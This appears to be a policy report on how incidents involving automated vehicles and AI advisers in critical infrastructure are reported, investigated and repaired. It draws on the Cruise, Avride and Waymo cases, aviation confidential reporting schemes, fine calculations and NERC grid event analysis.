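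Cruise had video of all this, and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before its staff met officials from several agencies the next day. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging at those meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed Cruise's cars, said the video it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had meant to show the full video but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

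At the time, the order required one written report within a day and another within ten days. Cruise's reports described the first impact but left out the dragging, an omission that a bad connection cannot explain.

The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the second movement from another government agency, then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, did not get the video until 19 October, after formally asking for information. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

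The penalties took longer:

- The utilities commission settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required Cruise to file extra reports for at least two years.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years.

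The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a company that was spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. But in designing a reporting scheme, the motive matters less than how easy the omission was. The dragging belonged in the narrative, where a writer can leave out a fact without stating anything false. If the form had included a yes-or-no question about whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact,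 Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging or lie.

The case also shows how much a regulator depends on evidence that the company holds. NHTSA checks reports against police records, news stories and complaints, which can reveal a crash that a company failed to report. Here the crash was already widely known, but the missing fact was on Cruise's video. NHTSA could ask for the video and vehicle data with every report of a death or serious injury, without waiting for anyone to verify them. That would be a much lighter duty than independently verifying every report.

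One case cannot show how often companies leave things out of their crash reports. Cruise's omission came to light within two weeks partly because several agencies were already examining the crash, which happened in the middle of a large city. A similar omission about a less serious crash, such as one that broke a cyclist's wrist, might never have been discovered.

### Avride, from crash reports to recall

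Avride tests automated cars in Texas and carries Uber passengers in Dallas. In its case, the scheme worked more or less as NHTSA intends. In US law a "recall" is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and the remedy can be a software update that the company has already installed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Avride reports crashes to NHTSA |
| 5 January to 26 March 2026 | Avride releases three software updates that restrict lane changes |
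| 27 April | The last of the three reaches every car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 26 June | NHTSA sends detailed questions |
| 7 August | Avride answers |
| 13 August | Avride's safety board decides that the earlier software warrants a recall |
| 19 August | Avride files the recall, covering 223 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation, cites crash reports filed under the order as the reason for it. Investigators had watched video of each crash. Cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects partly blocking the lane. One person reportedly suffered a minor injury.

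Even here, the counts differ. NHTSA counted 16 crashes but listed 18 report numbers, because one crash had three versions of its report. Avride says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that NHTSA cited 21 incidents.

Avride finished installing the main repair nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation, so the reports did not prompt that repair, at least not through NHTSA. The investigation did make the company look at the incidents together. Avride combined them with its records of near misses and operator takeovers, which the order does not require it to report, and concluded that a single defect had caused a group of the incidents. It also started installing another update, which warns the operator of a possible collision during a lane change. Judging by the timing, NHTSA's questions may have encouraged this update, but Avride does not give a reason for it.

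Each of these cars had a trained person in the driver's seat. According to Avride's recall report, the car could swerve with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. The company would have met a simple rule requiring human supervision, but the time-budget problem still arose. The crash reports alone cannot show how good the operators were, because they leave out the swerves that operators corrected.

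Crash reports about driver-assistance systems have also led to investigations. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It has since moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation.

### School buses and other failures without a crash

A reporting rule triggered only by crashes would not have caught a fault that Waymo introduced in an August 2025 software release. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. After the update, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove past the bus while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. None of them hit anyone, so the order did not require a report.

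Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA found out from the news, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation the agency opened on 17 October. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then wrote to the company about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented, and asked whether it planned a recall.

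Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company lists 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, after every affected car had received the correction, so the recall may have fixed only part of the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took up the case.

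In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without a collision. NHTSA refuses to collect reports of near misses. It is reasonable not to collect all of them, but requiring reports for a short list of serious failures, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance, would add few reports, and NHTSA would not have to rely on journalists to notice these failures.

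Recalls are no better than crash reports for ranking companies. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 over their behaviour in construction zones, its second recall in two months, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. The cars in a fleet usually all run the same software, so even a rare fault can lead to a recall of the whole fleet.

### British and UN rules

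Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on independent investigation. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and it must give the government safety information as ministers' regulations require. Withholding relevant safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who can enter premises and seize evidence to find out why an incident happened, not to assign blame. An inspector could have taken Cruise's video without relying on the company's account. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

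UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must monitor these systems in use and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Many countries in Europe and Asia apply the UN's vehicle regulations, but the United States does not.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to a vote in June. It would require manufacturers to report serious events promptly and to report regularly on how their systems perform in service. New UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to enter into force after a vote, so this one could not yet apply in early December 2026.

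## Getting people to report truthfully

Suppose a control-room operator accepts an AI adviser's recommendation to open a circuit breaker, sees a second line start to overload and closes the breaker again within a minute. Nobody loses power. A law that covers near misses would make this event reportable, but the operator may be the only person who knows about it. The operator could be reprimanded for reporting it and will probably face no consequences for staying silent. If it goes unreported, the adviser may make the same mistake on another shift.

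Companies have their own reasons not to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a Global Aviation Information Network group from airlines, unions and regulators, lists regulatory penalties, criminal prosecution, lawsuits and unfair publicity among the fears that discourage reporting. Infrastructure companies also worry that a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. A legal duty to report does not remove these fears, and a company can still file a report that leaves out the worst fact, as Cruise did.

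### Choosing the kind of scheme

A mandatory scheme lets the authority punish failure to report. It also helps an employee whose manager would rather not file a report, because the employee can point to the law. But it is hard to enforce for near misses, which often leave no trace outside the control room. People who report voluntarily usually want somebody to fix the problem, so their reports tend to be better, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. But the number of voluntary reports depends on publicity and on what people think they will gain, so it is a poor measure of how often a system fails.

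Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because the staff who receive them can phone the reporter and ask what was on the screen. The staff know the reporter's name but don't share it. Named reports are the easiest to investigate, if people are willing to file them.

Publishing reports lets customers and journalists check on both the company and its regulator, but keeping them confidential encourages people to report candidly and withholds technical details from attackers.

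It also matters who receives the report. A regulator can order a repair the same day, but it can also penalise the person who reported the fault. People have less to fear from a neutral body, which can do neither. However, that body must pass warnings to the regulator without revealing where they came from.

A law can make these choices differently for different events. A blackout is impossible to hide, so it makes sense to require a public report that names the company. If only two people know about a near miss, they are more likely to report it if they can do so confidentially to a neutral body.

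### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground about six weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots never received a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA pays NASA for support, but NASA funds the system's director itself so that the system stays independent, according to NASA (2016).

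The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic, dispatcher or anyone else describes a safety problem on a form. A strip on the form holds the reporter's identity.
2. NASA staff look for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
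3. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and alert the FAA and others who need to know.
4. They may contact the reporter to fill gaps in the account.
5. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter as a receipt. They keep no copy, and they delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.

NASA also removes company names, and it destroys the original reports after analysis, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

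The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents, and NASA will not hand over anything that reveals who filed it. But the FAA might learn of the same mistake in another way, for example from radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

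- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is that proof. The finding itself still counts, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in five years, but can file any number of reports. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own rules.

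Pilots were sceptical at first, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. By May 2017 the system had received more than 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017), and the FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA also receives close-call reports from US railways.

Reports from a grid control room would be harder to make anonymous than reports from flight crews. There are thousands of flights a day, so a report without names or flight numbers could describe many crews. But if a report describes a switching error in a particular city on a particular afternoon, colleagues can easily work out who was on shift. Deleting the place and time would protect the operator but might leave engineers with too little information to find the fault. A neutral body could reduce this problem by pooling reports from many utilities and publishing them months later.

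### Denmark before and after 2001

Publicity discouraged incident reporting in Danish aviation. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Christensen (2007), writing for the regulator in *Learning from Incidents*, recounted that the number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on national television, and a parliamentary committee took up the issue. Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001.

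The new scheme made reporting mandatory and punished failure to report with a fine. It also gave anyone who reported within 72 hours immunity from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Parliament exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality.

| Reports | Before | After |
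|---|---|---|
| Danish air traffic control, all types | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Danish air traffic control, aircraft too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Flight reports to the regulator | Earlier level | More than 75% higher |
| All reports to the regulator | No comparable total | 3,617 in 2002, and about 3,700 a year up to early 2007 |

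The jump from 15 to 980 is misleading because all 15 earlier reports seem to have concerned aircraft that came too close together. Reports of that kind roughly tripled, while most of the 980 covered less serious events that controllers had not reported before. The more modest figures for flight reports come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

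Denmark changed several things at once, so these figures cannot separate the effect of immunity from that of the threat of a fine. The fall after 1997 is better evidence of publicity's effect, since it followed forced disclosure and came before the other changes. The healthcare-quality publication PSQH describes the same pattern elsewhere. Reporting rose when schemes became confidential and dropped sharply, or stopped, when court cases threatened to expose the reporters.

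One detail of the Danish scheme would suit automated systems well. Pilots and controllers often witness each other's mistakes. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that a pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the same event. Staying silent is therefore risky, because the other person may report. An operating company could create a similar incentive by automatically logging every AI recommendation and giving immunity only to operators who report a bad approval before an auditor finds it in the log.

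An employer can grant reporters immunity and still act on safety problems their reports reveal. Investigators at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, can give management a reporter's name if the report reveals a lack of proficiency, gross negligence or substance abuse. The company may then retrain the controller or limit the positions they can work, but not as a punishment. A utility would need the same option for an operator who keeps approving dangerous recommendations.

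### The EU's just-culture rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* applied similar principles to aviation across the EU. It defines a "just culture" as one in which an organisation does not punish front-line staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason estimated that only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable.

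Unlike NASA's system, the EU scheme requires pilots, mechanics, controllers and others to report serious hazards, usually through their employers. Its protections also cover people whom somebody else names in a report:

- Governments must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because of a report.
- Nobody may use a report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
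- Employers may not penalise them on the basis of the report.

People lose this protection for wilful misconduct, or for a severe and obvious disregard of risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The protection also has a large gap, because the limit on government proceedings does not override national criminal law. A prosecutor in one country may be able to bring a case that would be impossible in another.

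The regulation requires governments to settle such conflicts in advance through arrangements between aviation authorities and the courts. According to a European Commission evaluation (2021), only seven countries had such an arrangement, and 11 had failed to appoint a body to enforce the just-culture rules. At an industry workshop, only four of 31 participants knew of such a body in their country. In small companies, colleagues could still sometimes identify people from the circumstances in a report, even when it named no one.

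Reports to the EU's central database still rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than the evaluation had forecast from air traffic and earlier trends. But the regulation also widened and standardised the duty to report, so immunity cannot explain the whole increase. More recently the rate has held steady at 32 to 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which regards a large number of reports as a sign of a mature safety culture. That is reasonable in aviation, where accidents are rare and reporting is well established. But if reports about a utility's new AI system doubled, staff might have become more candid or the system might have become worse.

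### Industry's objections to SB 833

The technology industry groups that opposed SB 833's reporting scheme, led by TechNet, worried more about companies than employees. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that reports would probably contain trade secrets and that the state might not be able to protect them from hackers or foreign adversaries. The bill also let the state publish individual events on a website, and the groups argued that with such short deadlines, the government could shape public opinion before anyone had established the facts.

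Existing laws partly address secrecy. The federal Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers security information that companies voluntarily submit under its protections. It exempts this information from public records requests, and bars its direct use in civil lawsuits if the company acted in good faith. The US energy regulator can keep sensitive details of the grid from the public. CIRCIA, the federal cyber-reporting law, exempts incident reports from disclosure and generally stops regulators from using them for enforcement. California also exempts infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give to its Office of Emergency Services.

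The California exemption is for information shared "voluntarily," but SB 833 would have compelled companies to report to that same office, so the exemption would probably not have applied. CIRCIA covers cyberattacks, not bad advice from an AI. These laws show that legislators can write such protections, but SB 833 needed its own. In its letter, TechNet acknowledged that statutory protections against disclosure could apply but argued that they would not be enough.

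Exempting reports from public disclosure does not protect them from hackers, so the best defence is to collect less information. A company reporting that an AI adviser treated an unavailable line as available need not include a network map, relay settings or the model's code. Inspectors can examine those at the company. The federal form for power cuts, DOE-417, already separates basic facts that the government may publish from a narrative that it can withhold. A state could similarly publish the time, place and harm immediately, and wait for the final report before publishing anything about the cause.

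The groups also objected that reporting would distract staff from fixing the problem. This is a strong argument against a long form due in four hours, but writing a few lines about what has happened takes minutes. Their warning that the "should have known" test could punish companies for undetectable failures was less convincing. The bill required only reasonable diligence, and without a test like this a company could avoid reporting by not looking for failures.

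Their best objection was that a software supplier might have had to report within hours on events that only its customer could see, because the scheme applied to any entity whose conduct could materially affect the infrastructure, including companies that did not run it. TechNet wanted to limit the duty to what the bill called operators, the state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure. That would have fixed the deadline problem, but suppliers would not have had to report what they knew about the same fault at other customers. A better rule would count a supplier's deadline from when a customer tells it about the failure.

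Lawsuits are harder to deal with. The Global Aviation Information Network describes two US air-crash cases in which the plaintiffs wanted an airline's confidential safety reports. One judge protected the programme, at least provisionally, and the other gave the plaintiffs access. A company therefore cannot promise its staff that their reports will stay confidential, because a court may later order their release.

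### What secrecy costs the public

In 1996 Congress required the FAA to protect safety information that companies supply voluntarily. The Global Aviation Information Network argues that the public loses nothing, because the FAA would not receive the information without this protection. The argument works for voluntary reports but is much weaker for mandatory ones, which the authority can demand.

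EU rules can keep safety information from the public even after a major disaster. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, two Dutch media companies asked their government for related safety information, and it refused. In January 2024 the EU's highest court upheld strict confidentiality for such information, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024). The court accepted that this could impair freedom of expression but found it proportionate. Neither the public nor the media has a right to the information "in any form", according to the ruling reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-451/22 / Judgment*.

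Journalists can look for other sources, and authorities can release information if doing so is compatible with aviation safety. But an authority that ignored a warning has a reason not to release it. The regulation requires each country to publish an annual review with anonymised totals, trends and the actions it has taken. Readers can use this review to spot a national problem but not to judge one company.

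If a water works' AI controller overdosed chlorine three times in a year, each time just below the level that requires a public warning, residents might see these events only as part of a national total under aviation-style secrecy. They could not ask why the works kept using the controller after the second overdose. SB 833 had a similar weakness even without its reporting scheme, because it exempted the summaries of agencies' annual assessments from California's public records law.

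The case for secrecy is much stronger for employees than for companies. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the company, the product, the software version, the harm and the repair, but keep employees' names and statements confidential. In a small control room this would not fully hide the operator's identity, so protection from dismissal would matter more there than anonymity.

### How large a fine has to be

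Suppose a company discovers a failure that nobody outside knows about. Disclosing it would cost an amount D in legal fees, claims and lost business. If the company stays silent, the authority discovers the failure with probability p, and the company then pays D anyway, plus a fine F. Reporting is cheaper when

D < p × (D + F)

Rearranging this gives the smallest sufficient fine and the smallest sufficient probability of detection:

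F > D × (1 − p) / p

p > D / (D + F)

If disclosure had cost $200,000, hiding the failure for a year would have added $26,000 at SB 833's maximum fine of $500 a week. Reporting would have been cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 200,000 ÷ 226,000, or about 88%. If the authority had found out after eight weeks, the fine would have been $4,000 and the threshold 98%.

| Chance of detection | Fine at which reporting becomes cheaper |
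|---|---|
| 90% | $22,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 25% | $600,000 |
| 10% | $1.8 million |
| 5% | $3.8 million |

At a 10% chance of detection, the full $26,000 penalty would have made reporting cheaper than silence only if disclosure cost less than about $2,900. The federal crash-reporting order allows penalties of $27,874 a day, so eight weeks of silence could cost about $1.56 million. With a penalty that size, reporting the same $200,000 problem becomes cheaper than silence once the chance of detection exceeds 11%.

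A $1 million fine can be too small to make a company report truthfully. California's AI safety law caps the fine at that amount even when 50 people are hurt or killed or damage reaches $1 billion, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The cap first proposed was ten times higher. If disclosure would cost a company $100 million, and being caught would cost it that plus the fine, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is above 99%. Nobody could hide a disaster of that size, but a company might hide its software's role in it.

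The calculation leaves out honesty, which motivates many companies, and the extra damage to a company when a cover-up is discovered. Cruise's fines were small, but it lost its permits. A regulator that can suspend a company's permission to use an automated system may therefore need a smaller fine, provided the company believes the regulator would use this power.

Weekly fines also make confessing less attractive the longer a company waits. After 40 weeks of silence, a company that confesses owes $20,000 more than one that reported on time. A large discount for companies that come forward before anyone asks would help. The fine for a false report should be much higher than the fine for a late one, or a company could save money by filing on time and lying.

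Protecting reports can encourage truthful reporting as much as raising the fine. If legal protections cut the cost of disclosure from $200,000 to $20,000, the fine needed at a 10% chance of detection falls from $1.8 million to $180,000. Better detection also reduces the fine needed. If inspectors raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50% by comparing more approval logs with outage records, a $200,000 fine would be enough without any new secrecy protections.

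## Turning a report into a repair

After a report is filed, somebody still has to judge how serious the event was, save the evidence, find the cause, correct the fault, warn others and check that the correction worked. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) sets out a voluntary procedure for most of this work on the North American grid. The procedure is separate from the brief mandatory notices under EOP-004, which report an event without explaining it.

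### Six steps on the grid

NERC shares the work with six regional bodies.

| Step | Who does it | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Categorise the event | The company proposes a category | Small events may fit none |
| 2. Hold a planning call | The company and its regional body | The call is optional |
| 3. Write a brief report | The company | The report may explain what happened but not why |
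| 4. Write a full analysis | The company or a joint team | NERC expects one only from category 3 upwards, unless somebody asks |
| 5. Publish a lesson | The company drafts it; NERC and technical groups review it | The company may not propose one |
| 6. Close the event | NERC and the regional body | They review documents and need not inspect the repair |

The category depends on the effect on the grid. These examples come from version 4.0 of the process. NERC has since issued version 5.0, so some thresholds may have changed.

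| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three or more major grid facilities fail unexpectedly, or a control centre's monitoring is seriously impaired for 30 minutes |
| 2 | Customers using 300 MW or more lose power for over 15 minutes |
| 3 | The grid loses 2,000 MW of demand or generation |
| 4 | The grid loses more than 5,000 MW |
| 5 | The grid loses 10,000 MW or more |

Suppose again that an AI adviser's mistake cuts off 60,000 Californian customers for five hours. The event would probably not qualify, because those customers use less than 300 MW and only one line tripped unexpectedly. The utility could still report it voluntarily, and NERC would class it as "category 0" or unqualified.

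An event is easier to categorise when software stops working than when it keeps running and gives bad advice. Losing automatic control of power stations for half an hour can put an event in category 1, but bad advice counts only if it causes a large enough loss.

### Saving the evidence

Restoring power comes first, so under NERC's *Blackout and Disturbance Response Procedures* (2014), investigators gathering early facts must interfere with grid operators as little as possible.

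Restoration can destroy evidence, however. NERC's *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020), a manual for classifying events, includes the label "Diagnostic Tools Lost" for cases where investigators can no longer work out the cause because log files, memory dumps or relay indications disappeared during troubleshooting, a reboot or restoration.

A regional body formally orders a company to retain its data only for events in category 3 or higher, and only if it or NERC thinks the order necessary. This suits big blackouts better than AI errors, which may be small and may leave logs that a server overwrites within days. An operating company could instead save its AI logs automatically whenever equipment trips within, say, an hour of a related recommendation.

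### Finding the cause

After the reports are submitted, analysts assign cause codes so that NERC can look for trends. Penney (2024) explains the code A2B6C04 in *Reliability 201*, a training session from the Texas regional body. "A2" means an equipment or material problem, "B6" means that something was defective or contaminated or had failed, and "C04" means that it had reached the end of its life. Analysts assign the codes last, because choosing one early could bias the investigation.

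In Penney's worked example, lightning strikes a power line and its relays disconnect it correctly, but two other lines trip as well. One has a relay that was wired wrongly because of a mistake in the circuit design, which went unnoticed in both the review and the commissioning tests. The other has a relay that is too sensitive. The engineer who chose its settings in 2002 has retired, and the analyst has to record that there is too little information to determine the root cause. The cause of a machine-learning model's error could become just as impossible to determine within months if the model's provider kept no record of the training data and tests.

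Investigations often fail to identify a root cause. Ruck (2024), in *Human and Organizational Performance*, reported that NERC had coded 1,790 events since 2010 and identified a root cause for 1,007 of them, or 56%. The rate for 2018 to 2022 was higher, at about 66%. Penney notes that 60% of cause analyses stopped at the "failure mode", meaning the way the failure appeared. "The transformer coil shorted" is a failure mode, while the breakdown of its insulation is the mechanism behind it. "The adviser recommended the wrong breaker" would be similarly incomplete.

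Individual human error accounted for only 3.6% of the root causes NERC identified, compared with 41% for organisational problems and 26% for design and engineering. This is partly because NERC treats a mistake as organisational if somebody else in the same position would probably have made it too. This is a good test for human oversight of AI. If a reviewer has 72 seconds for each recommendation and misses a bad one, most colleagues would probably miss it too, so the company should fix the workload.

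The 2020 manual has codes or labels for software failures, errors in grid models and vendor problems, but none for a trained model that runs normally but gives a wrong answer. NERC's policy is to add codes without removing old ones, so it could add a code for such errors without disrupting its trend data.

### Correcting the fault and warning others

NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes a failure caused by an alarm message that was one character too long. In December 2019 a grid company installed a weekly software update in which programmers had widened two number fields in the message by one digit each. The message grew from 79 characters to 81, but the program had room for only 80. When the alarm next went off, a critical task crashed, and the company lost automatic control of its power stations. The dispatcher switched to the other control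 centre, which had received the same update, and the alarm crashed the task there too.

The dispatcher told the power stations to hold their output. Staff restored automatic control by making the task ignore the alarm, and later that day they shortened the message to 72 characters. The company then required a named tester and evidence of a successful test before each update. Having a second control centre had not protected against the bug because both centres had it, and a second copy of an AI model would likewise not protect against a flaw in that model.

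NERC published the lesson four months later. It invited companies that had acted on the lesson to fill in a short survey, so it cannot know how many others ignored it. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more lessons in June, one about a SCADA system switching to its backup.

Published lessons are anonymous, and they omit details about a vendor's product unless someone has discussed them with the vendor. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a utility reading about a faulty switching adviser may not be able to tell that it uses the same one.

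NERC can also send alerts to the companies registered with it. NERC's *About Alerts* defines three levels:

- Level 1 gives information, and companies need not respond.
- Level 2 recommends specific actions, and companies must respond.
- Level 3 sets out actions that NERC considers essential, and its board must approve the alert first.

Alerts can follow the first events by years. Solar plants near Odessa, Texas, performed abnormally in disturbances in 2021 and 2022, and NERC issued a level 2 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023), in March 2023. Alerts about data centres and similar computing loads took longer. According to *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), NERC had been analysing their unexpected disconnections since 2022. It issued a level 2 alert in September 2025, and its board approved a level 3 alert in April 2026. The deadline for the level 3 alert was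 3 August, according to The Electricity Forum's *NERC Level 3 Alert Raises Urgency on Data Centers*.

A fault in an AI model that 30 utilities use over the internet could recur the same night. A level 1 alert would suit this case because it does not need a board vote, but NERC would first have to know which product was involved.

### Checking that the correction worked

Turning reports into repairs is the weakest part of the grid process. NERC and the regional body can close an event after reviewing the documents, although they follow up on recommendations after the largest events. Repairs often seem to come late. In Ruck's figures, analysts cited a slow response to a known or repeated problem 99 times and a failure to make good use of earlier experience 62 times.

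Relay errors get closer attention in at least one region. According to the *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body, a peer group reviews the reports every quarter, and companies then resubmit them with clarifications and corrections. A similar group could check whether a company's explanation of an AI error accounts for the evidence, but somebody would still have to test the repair.

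### A water works that ran short

Water inspectors in England investigate more directly. They can visit the site of an event and interview people, and companies must by law give them information about it (Drinking Water Inspectorate, 2026). After an event at Brixham, the same small team investigated and handled the court proceedings. The inspectors have more power than NERC's analysts, but this arrangement also gives companies reason to choose their words carefully.

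The Inspectorate received notice of 586 water quality events in England in 2025. The Water Report lists none as major, seven as serious, 168 as significant and most of the rest as minor or not significant. Sorting events by severity lets a small staff concentrate on the worst.

One case that year was a failure at the Pembury treatment works, which helps supply Tunbridge Wells. Repeated shutdowns cut its output until it could no longer keep a storage reservoir supplied. Customers lost supply, and the company told people to boil their water so that the works could operate outside its normal limits for cloudiness. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) examined site logs, SCADA trends, samples and five years of data on the incoming water, and concluded that the failure was foreseeable and preventable. The works had shown earlier signs of instability that nobody had properly followed up.

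A second assessment of the event by the Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) criticised the company's reporting. The company had called in tankers and asked other companies for help before it formally notified the inspectors on 30 November. Its three-day and 20-day reports lacked critical information. The company had also failed to learn from a 2018 freeze and several supply failures around Tunbridge Wells in 2022 and 2023, and reports of those events had evidently not changed how it prepared.

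The Inspectorate also judges the quality of a company's investigation. Its *Top 20 scoring compliance failures* lists a 2025 event at a Yorkshire works with the entry "No root cause found- Investigation not satisfactory". In the 2024 figures in its *Water quality events*, nine of more than 500 events had a satisfactory investigation that found no root cause. The water list counts "plant failure" as a cause, which NERC would probably treat as a failure mode, so the water record may not be as much better than NERC's as it looks.

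### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the road regulator, took 20 months to investigate.

The car's records let investigators follow the software's decisions. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the history of her movement, so it kept failing to predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency braking delayed its response by a second. The operator had been looking at a phone.

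The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. An investigation that looked only at the operator's phone use would have left the problems with the software and supervision unrepaired.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Replaying an event like this is a good first test of a repair. But engineers who know what the software should have done can fix that one case without fixing the general fault, so they should also run tests that vary the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the angle.

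### When the software learns

An investigator can test a relay years after an event with the same current and expect the same result, but an AI adviser may have changed since then, particularly if it runs on the provider's servers. Even the same version may give a different answer, because some models generate words partly at random and small rounding differences can accumulate. The adviser may also look up live data that has since changed.

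Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 2% of runs with the same input. The chance that the mistake never appears in 50 replays is 0.98^50, or about 36%. An investigator who stopped there could easily conclude that the model was not at fault, and an engineer could conclude that a useless repair had worked. It takes about 150 replays to reduce the chance of missing the mistake to 5%.

The fault may also lie with a provider that serves many companies. Each utility can examine its own control room, but only the provider can examine the training data and see whether other customers have had the same problem. NERC's manual has a cause code for vendors that communicate poorly about the extent of a problem, but NERC's process relies on the utility to report. Vehicle recalls are a better model for shared software because they start from the product and cover every affected car.

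### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

In the Californian example, the adviser treated a line that was out for repair as available. An investigator would need these records to find out why:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Whether a recent change introduced the mistake |
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Whether the outage list was wrong or the model misread a correct one |
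| Full output | Whether the adviser warned that it was uncertain |
| What the person saw | Whether the screen displayed that warning and the line's true status |
| What the person did | Whether the operator checked the outage list before approving |
| Timestamps from synchronised clocks | Whether the list changed between the recommendation and the approval |

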